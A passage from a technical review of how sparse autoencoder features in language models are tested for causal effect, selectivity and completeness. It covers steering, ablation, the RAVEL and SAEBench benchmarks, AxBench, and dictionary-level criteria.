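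The first three rows also fit a simpler explanation, that the feature only promotes error messages. A high value would then produce a false message, and a very negative value would suppress the real one and leave 3 as the obvious continuation. The last row is harder to explain this way, because the model corrected the spelling instead of just leaving out a message. But Templeton and colleagues warn that this result is sensitive to the details of the prompt. Clamping the feature to −5 times the maximum also goes far beyond removing it, so setting it to zero would more directly test whether the model needs it to detect a bug.

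The evidence for another feature from the same dictionary is more balanced because it comes from both the feature's natural strength and an extreme value. The feature fires on functions that add, including those that add only by calling another function, but not on functions that multiply. At its natural strength, it was among the ten features with the highest attributions when the model had to run code containing an addition function. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum on code that multiplied 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 instead of 2 and explain that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

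### Why firing and effect come apart

In an SAE, the encoder weights determine when a feature fires, and the feature's direction determines what changes when someone alters it. Both are trained only to help reconstruct the activation vector sparsely. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for anything that varies in the activations, including information that later layers don't use. The feature for "be" in "want to be" may be an example. Once the model has computed a representation of John wanting to be alone, later layers may not use the exact wording.

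Arad and colleagues (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which affect the output in a way a person can understand. They scored features separately on each role and found that few score highly on both. Features that do both, such as the ones for code errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, may therefore be exceptions. Tarng and colleagues' experiments with drawings fit this distinction, since features that promoted a word such as "smile" worked better for steering than features that responded to such a word.

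A low-compute way to look for output features is to apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which gives the words that the direction promotes most strongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions written from this kind of information captured a feature's effects better than descriptions written from activating texts, and that combining the two sources worked best overall. However, the logit lens shows only direct effects on the output. A feature in a middle layer may work mainly by changing what later layers compute, and the list of promoted words may then look meaningless.

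Menon and colleagues studied SAE features in small models trained on formal languages. These are artificial languages with exact rules, so researchers know which properties of the input matter. Some features tracked these properties, but changing the features had no effect on the model's computation. Menon and colleagues concluded that SAE training should reward causal effect directly instead of relying on sparsity to produce it.

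### Features for single words

Features for a single word are the easiest to check, because their meaning is rarely in doubt. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied them in six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* For their ablation tests, they chose features whose directions closely resembled one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. They ablated each feature wherever it fired in 4,096 passages and recorded the change in that token's logit. As controls, they ablated other features with similar average activations from the same SAE.

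In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls did. This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but it is often small. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. A drop of 0.26 reduces the odds of the token by about 23%, and a drop of 0.02 reduces them by only 2%. The kind of word mattered too:

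| Kind of word | Average change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.52 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.22 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.07 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.06 | 13% |

The word "necessary" in the title is also too strong for what the test can show. The logits at any position are predictions of the next token, so if a feature fires on "bridge", the test measures whether the model becomes less likely to write "bridge" next, not whether it misunderstands the "bridge" it has just read.

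This test may also be circular. Gemma models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into logits, so removing a direction that resembles a token's embedding will tend to lower that token's logit, especially in late layers, where little computation remains. To account for this, Cho and colleagues compared the features with controls whose directions were equally close to an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked, so the selection method doesn't explain the whole effect.

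They also measured how much each ablation disrupted the layers in between. Ablating early features hardly changed the final logit, but it caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption to later layers as ablating late features did, probably in part because early features have more layers after them to disrupt. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly dismiss an early feature as inactive.

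The results also varied between sets of SAEs. After ablating a feature, Cho and colleagues used the logit lens at the same layer to check the new rank of the feature's token. The token stayed within twice its original rank for 62–71% of features with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2, and for 96–98% with the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers infer that other features in the Llama Scope SAEs carry the same information as the ablated one. However, the rank would also change little if the ablated feature never had much effect, and the difference between the two sets could come from the models rather than the SAEs.

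A better comparison used two kinds of SAE on the same Gemma models. Across 627 pairs of features for the same tokens, ablating features from one kind disrupted later layers more than ablating features from the other. A feature's causal role therefore depends partly on the SAE it comes from, perhaps because some SAEs represent a word with one feature while others use several.

### Effects that change with the context

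Even a feature with a clear causal role may affect the output differently from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 2B with three SAE designs. To find features that matter in each of four tasks, they collected the features active on at least 90% of the task's examples and ablated them all together at the last token of the prompt. They compared the result with ablating 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features fire. The model had answered every example correctly before the ablation. The table gives its accuracy afterwards for two of the designs, with the number of ablated features in brackets.

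| Task | TopK SAE, selected set | TopK SAE, random sets | ReLU SAE, selected set | ReLU SAE, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 65% (5) | 96% | 96% (5) | 98% |
| Give the label that belongs to certain trigger words | 18% (9) | 94% | 77% (25) | 93% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 47% (22) | 96% | 71% (78) | 94% |
| Translate a word | 73% (14) | 98% | 90% (27) | 99% |

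Removing nine of the about 65,000 features in the TopK dictionary nearly destroyed the model's ability to give the right label. Removing random sets of nine active features did less damage, so the effect depends on which features are removed. We can't tell from this experiment what the nine features contribute. A feature that is active on almost every example could help with the labelling itself, or it could carry more general information, such as that an answer comes next.

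Hoang and colleagues then ablated features one at a time. For each context a, they recorded the change in every token's logit as one long vector, Δ_a. If the feature always has the same kind of effect, these vectors all point the same way. Their average agreement over n contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

If removing a feature for France always lowers "Paris" and "French" in the same proportion, C is 1. If it lowers only "Paris" in one context, only "French" in another and only "euro" in a third, C is 0, even though each effect makes sense. The researchers also looked for more complex patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions.

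Very few of the features tested had effects in one consistent direction. The researchers had selected features 239 times across the four tasks and three SAE designs, choosing some features for several tasks. Three of these selections had effects in one consistent direction, 74 had diffuse or high-dimensional effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the method could detect. Hoang and colleagues also tested features selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Low-dimensional patterns were more common, at 14–36% depending on the SAE.

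A feature that takes part in copying must affect the logits differently in different prompts, because the model has to raise the logit of "apple" to copy "apple" and the logit of "car" to copy "car". This variation isn't a defect, but it means that turning the feature up can't be expected to change the output in a fixed way. The result for the country features is a bigger problem for steering, because their concepts don't change from prompt to prompt as the copied word does.

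The study covers one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature, and its categories depend on thresholds that the researchers chose. It measured the effects of removing features that were active at their natural strengths. Clamping a feature to many times its maximum may well have a more uniform effect, because the feature would overwhelm the rest of the context.

### Features that match but never fire

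The underlying directions in a real model are unknown, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with known ones. The model compresses 32 synthetic concepts into eight dimensions, and during training it kept 22 of them and dropped ten. Bal trained SAEs on this model and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the concept's underlying direction. This kind of test is common on synthetic data, but it checks only the feature's direction, not whether the feature ever fires.

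In a badly trained SAE, the matched feature never fired on its concept in 17 of 22 cases (77%), compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a well-trained one. Some of these features matched their concept's direction almost perfectly, but Bal calls them all causally inert because ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing.

One of the two causes was competition between features in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each input. A feature can have the right direction but still be weaker than k others on every input, so it is never kept. This was mainly a problem in the badly trained SAE.

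The other cause is the toy model's geometry, and better SAE training did not remove it. The model stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, u and −u, so a feature with direction u matches both concepts if the sign is ignored. When the second concept appears, the input is −u. If the encoder weights also point along u, the dot product is −1 and the ReLU turns it into zero, so the feature stays inactive. But clamping the feature to a negative value adds −u to the activation, which is the second concept's direction. In five such pairs, ablating the feature had no effect, while steering with it was highly specific. A monitor built on the feature would never detect the second concept, even though the feature could be used to produce it.

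The 77% may not generalize, because it comes from a deliberately simple synthetic setting with a poor SAE and 22 concepts. It also counts only features that fail to fire, not those that fire without effect. Part of the problem with opposite directions would disappear if the matching took sign into account. Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, where only seven of 83 concepts had a matching feature and one of the seven was inert. That is too few to estimate a rate for real models, but it supports the point that a good match in direction is not evidence that a feature works.

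### AxBench and the choice of feature

If features are to be used for control, they also have to compete with simpler methods. A common alternative is a steering vector, which researchers make by taking the average activation on texts with a concept and subtracting the average on texts without it:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

They then add a multiple of v to the model's activations, much as they would add a feature's direction. This method doesn't require an SAE, but it does require separate examples for each concept.

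Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with steering vectors in seven cases, making each vector from only a few examples. For gender bias and agreement, the vectors worked about as well as the features. In the other five cases, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features steered the model usefully. The comparison favoured the features because the researchers had chosen cases where feature steering already worked. They note that steering vectors made from more examples might do as well or better.

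Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale with Gemma 2 models in their AxBench benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion. Prompting the model to write about the concept worked best, and simple steering vectors also beat SAE features. A language model graded each output on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero. An output that mentioned the concept in every sentence but ignored the instruction would score badly.

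However, Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature for each concept by its published description. Such descriptions usually come from the texts that activate a feature, so they are a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad and colleagues first discarded features with little understandable effect on the output. Steering with the remaining features worked two to three times as well, which closed much of the gap with methods trained on labelled examples.

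This reply explains much of the AxBench result, but it also means that a feature's description is not enough to choose it for steering. Anyone who wants to control a model also has to measure the feature's effect on the output. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers.

A feature can have a causal effect on the model's output even if a prompt changes that output more effectively. A prompt works through all the mechanisms the model has for following instructions, and a single feature is only a small part of them. If clamping a feature described as representing sarcasm makes the model somewhat more sarcastic, the description has passed a causal test, even if asking for sarcasm would have worked better. The AxBench results are a serious objection to using SAE features for control, but a much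 weaker objection to using them for explanation.

### Confounds in causal tests

Steering experiments typically use unnatural strengths, as the Golden Gate Bridge intervention did. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength needed varied between features. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down and might repeat one token forever. Even before the model breaks down, an effect may stop reflecting the feature's normal role. Reporting the output across a range of strengths would help, because an effect that appears gradually from natural values upwards is more credible than one that appears only at an extreme value. Researchers can also use values the feature takes on other inputs, as Bogdanov and Huang did when they swapped values between languages.

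Ablation stays closer to natural values, but it can miss a feature's role when another part of the model can produce the same effect. Suppose the output equals the strength of the stronger of two features, which have strengths 5 and 4. Ablating the stronger one lowers the output by only 1, and ablating the weaker one has no effect, but ablating both lowers the output by 5. Attribution would also be misleading here, because it would credit the stronger feature with the full 5 and the weaker one with nothing. If ablating a single feature has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is inert, and researchers should also ablate related features together.

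Later layers can also hide a feature's effect. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. Researchers can separate a feature's direct effect from this compensation by holding the later layers' outputs at their original values while ablating the feature. The small effects that Cho and colleagues found for many early features could partly reflect compensation, but their rank measure can't be used to test this because it is computed at the same layer as the ablation.

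Finally, an experiment needs a control for the size of the disturbance, such as a random direction of the same length or another feature of similar strength. The control is essential when the outcome is general damage, such as a fall in accuracy, and both Hoang and colleagues and Cho and colleagues included one. It matters less when the outcome is specific, such as a model claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge, because a random change is unlikely to produce it.

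The code error feature is somewhere in between. Error messages are common in transcripts of Python sessions, so a disrupted model might produce one whichever feature was clamped. Clamping a few random features to 3 times their maximum on the same prompt would have shown how often that happens. This control wouldn't reveal unwanted side effects, such as changing a city's language when the aim was to change only its country.

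## Whether an intervention changes only what it should

An intervention can have the predicted effect and still cause unwanted changes elsewhere. Suppose a researcher alters a model's "country" feature for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan. The model should still answer that people in Paris speak French, unless it works out the language from the country. If it now answers "Japanese", the feature may represent something broader than a country, such as everything associated with Japan. Anyone using features to control a model also needs to know about such side effects, because they could matter more than the intended change.

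### Moving Paris to Japan

The standard test of this kind comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities, the dataset lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude, and 150 prompt templates ask about them. For SAE features, the test works as follows:

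1. Choose an attribute, such as a city's country, and keep the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Select the features that carry the attribute. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the country from the feature activations, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and kept the features whose weights stayed above a threshold.
3. Run the model on a prompt about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the values of the selected features at the last token of the city's name.
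4. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", but give the selected features their Tokyo values at the last token of "Paris". The answer should become "Japan".
5. Make the same replacement in prompts about the other attributes of Paris. Those answers should stay as they were.

Since every transplanted value comes from a real prompt, the test avoids the extreme strengths that make many steering results hard to interpret.

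The cause score is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the model gives the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the model keeps its original answer, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

Suppose a researcher asks about the country, language and continent of Paris in ten wordings each, with Tokyo as the other city. The scores below are invented:

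| What the researcher replaces | "Japan" | "French" | "Europe" | Cause | Isolation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 features | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| The whole activation vector | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

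Replacing the 50 features changes the country more reliably than replacing the five, but it also changes most of the other facts about Tokyo. In the real experiments, too, replacing more features generally raised the cause score and lowered isolation. A combined score of 0.50 is a poor result, because a researcher can get it by replacing everything or by doing nothing, as the last two rows show.

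This matters for the original results, which Huang and colleagues obtained with Llama 2 7B, an older model from Meta. They tested each method on entities it had not seen in training and, separately, on new prompt templates:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

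The highest-scoring method, distributed alignment search, learns a set of directions from interventions like those in the test. Its multi-task version is trained for isolation as well as cause. Whole-vector replacement averaged below 50% because its two scores added up to only about 81%, so even replacing the entire vector at that token often failed to produce the new answer.

The SAE did better than replacing the whole vector, but its average score was about the same as the score for no intervention. The way the researchers used it could be part of the reason. It had only 16,384 features, and the classifier chose among them by what they respond to, which is a poor guide to what they affect. The experiment also fed the model the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, so a poor reconstruction could change answers by itself.

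Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included RAVEL in *SAEBench*, their suite of SAE tests, and removed the problem of feature selection. They trained a mask, with one on-off switch for each feature, to maximise cause and isolation together. They used 7,000 examples for training and another 3,000 for testing. This version measures whether a dictionary contains any set of features that separates the attributes, but not whether anyone could find that set by reading descriptions.

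A supervised method that could also choose its own directions, trained as a reference point, scored 0.87 on a smaller selection of attributes for cities and Nobel laureates. That score isn't comparable with the Llama results, but it shows that these attributes can largely be separated. If an SAE scores far lower on the same attributes, its features are probably at fault, not just the way the model stores the facts.

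### When another answer ought to change

RAVEL treats every change to another attribute as a failure, even when the change follows logically from the intended one. If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, the isolation score is higher when the model still places Paris in Europe. If a model derives the continent from the country, even a perfect country feature would lose points, because changing the country would also change the continent.

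Whether a change is a side effect or a consequence therefore depends on how the model stores the facts. Huang and colleagues could separate Llama's features for continent and language, but not those for country and language or for latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods in the study had difficulty with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. This suggests a limit in the model itself, at least at the last token of the name, the only place the researchers intervened.

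For cities, ordinary distributed alignment search found features that also changed the continent and time zone, regardless of which attribute it targeted. Training it to leave other attributes unchanged removed most of these effects. Llama must therefore represent the continent in a way that allows it to stay fixed while other attributes change, even though a city's country determines its continent.

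How well features separate attributes also depends on the layer. For the best country features, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An SAE from an early layer could fail the test because the model has not yet separated the attributes there.

Scoring would be fairer if researchers specified beforehand which answers should change and which should not. That is easy for "country" and "continent", but the link between country and language is looser. Reassigning Paris to Japan wouldn't change what its residents speak, though a model that learned about cities mostly from encyclopedias might reasonably predict Japanese.

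### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The other two selectivity tests in SAEBench use classifiers instead of the model's answers. One of them, spurious correlation removal, uses short biographies of professors and nurses. The researchers train a linear classifier to tell the professions apart, but only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They train a second classifier to recognise gender, use attribution to find the SAE features that contribute most to it, and ablate those features in the activations that the biased classifier takes as input. They then test the biased classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession.

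If A_base is its accuracy on the balanced set before the ablation, A_abl its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias, the score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% right, the ablation raises this to 81%, and an unbiased classifier gets 95%. The score is 21/35, or 0.6, which means the ablation removed 60% of the damage from the bias. The score can be low for two reasons. The chosen features may contain only part of the information about gender, so the classifier still uses the rest. Or they may also carry information about nursing, so ablating them removes something the classifier needs.

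Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features they ablated (set to zero) from 5 to 500. They based their main results on ablating 20, few enough for a person to inspect. They chose ablation over steering because ablation removes a concept only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

Targeted probe perturbation applies the same idea to several classes at once and doesn't need a built-in bias. For biographies, the classes are accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and film-makers. Each class gets its own classifier and its own set of SAE features. The researchers ablate one class's features and check how much accuracy every classifier loses. Let A_j be the normal accuracy of the classifier for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after they ablate the features for class i. In terms of lost accuracy, the score is

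$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{ii}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{ij})$$

For example, if ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the other four classifiers' accuracy by an average of 3 points, the score is 25 − 3 = 22 points. An ablation that lowers all five accuracies equally scores zero, even if the drop is large.

On both of these tests and on RAVEL, the standard ReLU SAE did worse than all six newer designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared. The two classifier tests measure whether the activations hold gender and profession in separate features. But they do not run the rest of the language model, so they do not show how the same ablation would affect the later layers.

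SAEBench's unlearning test does score the model's answers. It selects features that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia, and clamps them to negative values whenever they fire. A dictionary scores well if this makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology while keeping at least 99% accuracy on questions it could already answer about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. None of these subjects is close to microbiology, so an intervention that also removed harmless knowledge of bacteria could still score well.

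### A supervised dictionary as a reference point

A weak result on any of these tests doesn't show how well a good dictionary would have done. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) answered this question for one narrow task by building a dictionary by hand. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once, in this case "Mary".

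They chose this task because Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 how GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, solves it. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, detect which name is repeated and where. Other heads then ignore that name and copy the remaining one to the output. Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which of them comes first.

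Makelov and colleagues made one feature for every value of every attribute by subtracting averages. The feature for Mary as the indirect object is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \bar{a}_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} - \bar{a}$$

where the first term is the average activation over sentences in which Mary is the indirect object, and the second is the average over all sentences. Adding the three relevant features to the overall average gives an approximation of the activation on any sentence. To change Mary to Alice, one subtracts the Mary feature and adds the one for Alice. They put this dictionary and several SAEs through three tests.

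The sufficiency and necessity tests assess the reconstruction as a whole. For sufficiency, the researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and check how strongly the model still favors "Mary" over "John". For necessity, they remove what the dictionary captured, leaving the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the model then performs as badly as it does with the average alone, the error contained nothing necessary for the task. Ordinary SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not.

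The sparse control test checks whether changing a couple of features can edit one attribute. The researchers removed one SAE feature and added another, choosing the pair that brought the activation closest to that of the edited sentence. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the edited sentence's real activation.

Success alone would not show selectivity. A dictionary could have a single feature for "Mary is the indirect object, John is the subject, and Mary comes first", and swapping that feature would replace all three attributes at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The weight of feature i is its share of the reconstruction:

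$$w_i = \frac{f_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b)}{\lVert \hat{x} - b \rVert^2}$$

The weights add up to 1. If three features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the last one takes away a fifth of the reconstruction, while swapping the all-in-one feature would take away all of it.

To test interpretation, the researchers chose which features to edit by their meaning. They scored each feature against descriptions such as "Mary is the indirect object" using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the description is true when the feature fires) and recall (how often the feature fires when the description is true). They then edited the sentence using the features that best matched the attribute's old and new values. A feature passes only if it both responds to the attribute and changes it.

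The standard ReLU SAEs were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs performed nearly as well as the dictionary, as did, to a lesser extent, gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Both came closest when the researchers could use whichever features worked best, so choosing features by their meaning reduced performance somewhat. Many features still had a clear interpretation, with an F1 score above 0.8.

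This is one of the better results for SAEs, but the conditions were favourable. The successful SAEs were trained on sentences from the task, and the TopK ones kept three features active, matching the number of attributes. General-purpose SAEs, the kind researchers would use when they don't know what to look for, did worse. The sentences also follow a fixed template, and the researchers had to know the three attributes in advance.

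### Separate responses and independent effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers cannot judge an intervention's selectivity just from what a feature responds to. For example, intervening on a feature that fires for scientific subjects and ignores tense and sentiment may change more than the subject.

They generated about 383,000 training sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They could set how often two concepts occurred together, for instance by making most scientific sentences positive. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B for these sentences.

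The features looked good when judged by their responses. Most carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. A classifier limited to k features kept improving until k reached about 10. When the correlation between two concepts in the training sentences rose above 0.5, most methods, including supervised classifiers, became worse at identifying them.

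The researchers then took the feature most correlated with each concept and clamped it to five times its maximum. A classifier on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. (The log-odds of a concept with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) If Δ_ij is the change in concept j from steering the feature for concept i, two ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{Selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ij}|} \qquad \text{Independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \neq i} |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

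The sums leave out Δ_ii itself. They also leave out other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more scientific ought to make it less like news. Selectivity is high if a feature affects little besides its own concept, and independence is high if other features have little effect on that concept. The averages for two SAE designs were:

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
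|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For the science feature, that sum covers seven side effects (on two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so the average one would be a little over half the size of the intended effect. That is still a lot for a feature that supposedly represents only science. Some features did much better than average, and a few had a selectivity above 1.

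Correlated training data doesn't explain the problem, because the scores were already low at a correlation of 0.1 and did not consistently fall when it rose to 0.9. The features also don't interfere with each other's effects. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one separately (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). They call such features disjoint, which they distinguish from independent.

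A small example shows how features can be disjoint without being independent. Suppose the later layers read "science" from the first coordinate of a two-number activation vector, and "positive" as 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. The science feature has direction (1, 0) and the positive feature (0, 1):

| Steering | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
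| Science feature, by 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Positive feature, by 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 7 |

The effects add up perfectly, but steering the science feature also makes the text more positive. This side effect comes from the feature's direction and how later layers process it, so examining when the feature fires can't reveal it. Steering would have the same effect even if the feature had never fired on a cheerful sentence.

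Additive side effects are at least predictable. In this example, a researcher could cancel the unwanted change by also steering the positive feature by −3.75. This is practical with four concepts, but with millions of features the researcher would first have to notice the side effect.

When Mueller and colleagues selected features by their effect, using gradient attribution instead of correlation, steering became stronger but slightly less selective. Attribution finds features that strongly change the target concept, regardless of what else they change. To make steering more selective, a selection method would have to penalise side effects directly, as the learned mask for RAVEL does.

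Some of the side effects may come from the language models rather than the SAEs. The models learned from ordinary text, where subject and tone often go together, so making a sentence more scientific could change its tone with any steering method. Steering the same sentences with a supervised method trained to change only the intended concept would help separate the two causes.

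## What the whole set of features should look like

The tests so far examine features one at a time or in small groups, but a dictionary of good features can still contain duplicates or lack a concept that an answer depends on.

### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang begin with what an explanation needs. An explanation attributes an answer to certain units, and readers can tell what it means only if each concept has its own unit and each unit its own concept. Such a one-to-one match can fail in four ways, which gives four criteria:

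| Criterion | What the match requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features stand for the same concept | Two features both stand for dogs |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | The model knows about otters, but no feature stands for them |
| Monosemanticity | No two concepts share a feature | One feature fires on dogs and on tax law |
| No unused units | Every feature stands for some concept | A feature never fires |

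The fifth criterion is that few units should be active on each input. A dictionary could pair features with concepts perfectly and still fail this criterion by activating a thousand features on one token. Zhang and Wang add it because nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

A dictionary can meet the first four criteria together only if it is exactly the right size. Suppose a layer represents 100 concepts. With 80 features, at least 20 concepts must go without a feature or share one with another concept. With 120 features, at least 20 features must be duplicates or go unused. Nobody knows the right size for a real model, and it depends on how finely one divides the concepts, since "dog" could count as one concept or as several hundred breeds. Zhang and Wang accept that monosemanticity has a definite meaning only after someone fixes the level of detail.

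In practice, researchers estimate completeness by explained variance, unused units by the share of features that never fire, and the number of active units by L0. Explained variance is a particularly rough measure because a concept that appears on one token in a billion hardly affects it. A dictionary can therefore lack thousands of rare concepts and still score well.

Zhang and Wang measure redundancy by comparing the features' directions, not their encoder weights. Two features with the same encoder weights would always fire together at the same strength. Training would then tend to merge them into one feature with direction d_i + d_j, which gives the same reconstruction with fewer active features. The loss does not favor merging two features that share a direction but fire on different inputs, so these duplicates can survive.

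The criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because they don't test whether later layers use a feature on a particular prompt. For example, the feature for "be" in "want to be" could have a clear meaning and no duplicate but still have little influence on whether the model concludes that John feels sad.

### The features with the largest share of activation

An average score for a dictionary counts every feature equally, although some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang measure this with a feature's share of the total activation on an input:

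$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

If three features are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total activation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The researchers evaluated more than 600 SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. If activation were split evenly among 4,000 features, any ten would supply 0.25%.

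Zhang and Wang then sorted each dictionary's features into quarters by average share and tested how well the features' descriptions predicted their activations. They gave a language model a feature's description and three texts, on which the feature had a low, a medium and a high activation, and asked it to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the quarter with the largest average shares and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

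The 2.3-point gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs and persisted among features that fire about equally often. The gap varied by type of SAE. In BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once, accuracy was 61.5% in the top quarter and 69.9% in the bottom quarter. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap.

The features with the largest shares were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

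Some of these partners divide a single role between them, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. One SAE for Pythia-160M has a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In the test text they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their directions are similar, though (cosine 0.74), and adding either one to prompts where neither feature was active raised the logit of "aim" by about the same amount (0.56 and 0.61). Descriptions of the texts that activate them would make the two features look unrelated, and an explanation would include one or the other depending on the context, even where their effect was the same.

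Zhang and Wang go too far when they describe the features with large shares as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. A share of activation measures how much a feature contributes to the SAE's code for an input. In the two case studies on Claude 3 Sonnet, how strongly a feature activated was a poor guide to the effect of ablating it. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the features that a researcher will meet most often, which are not necessarily the ones that most influence the output.

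### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested completeness on families of related concepts, such as the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for matching features, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named the concept, took the five most active features on the last token and had the model describe what each one fires on. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Even in the dictionary of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

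The true figure could be somewhat higher, since a borough's feature might rank sixth or have a poor description. The reconstruction may also still contain the information when a feature is missing. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. But an explanation would have to mention both, and someone searching the dictionary for New York City would find neither.

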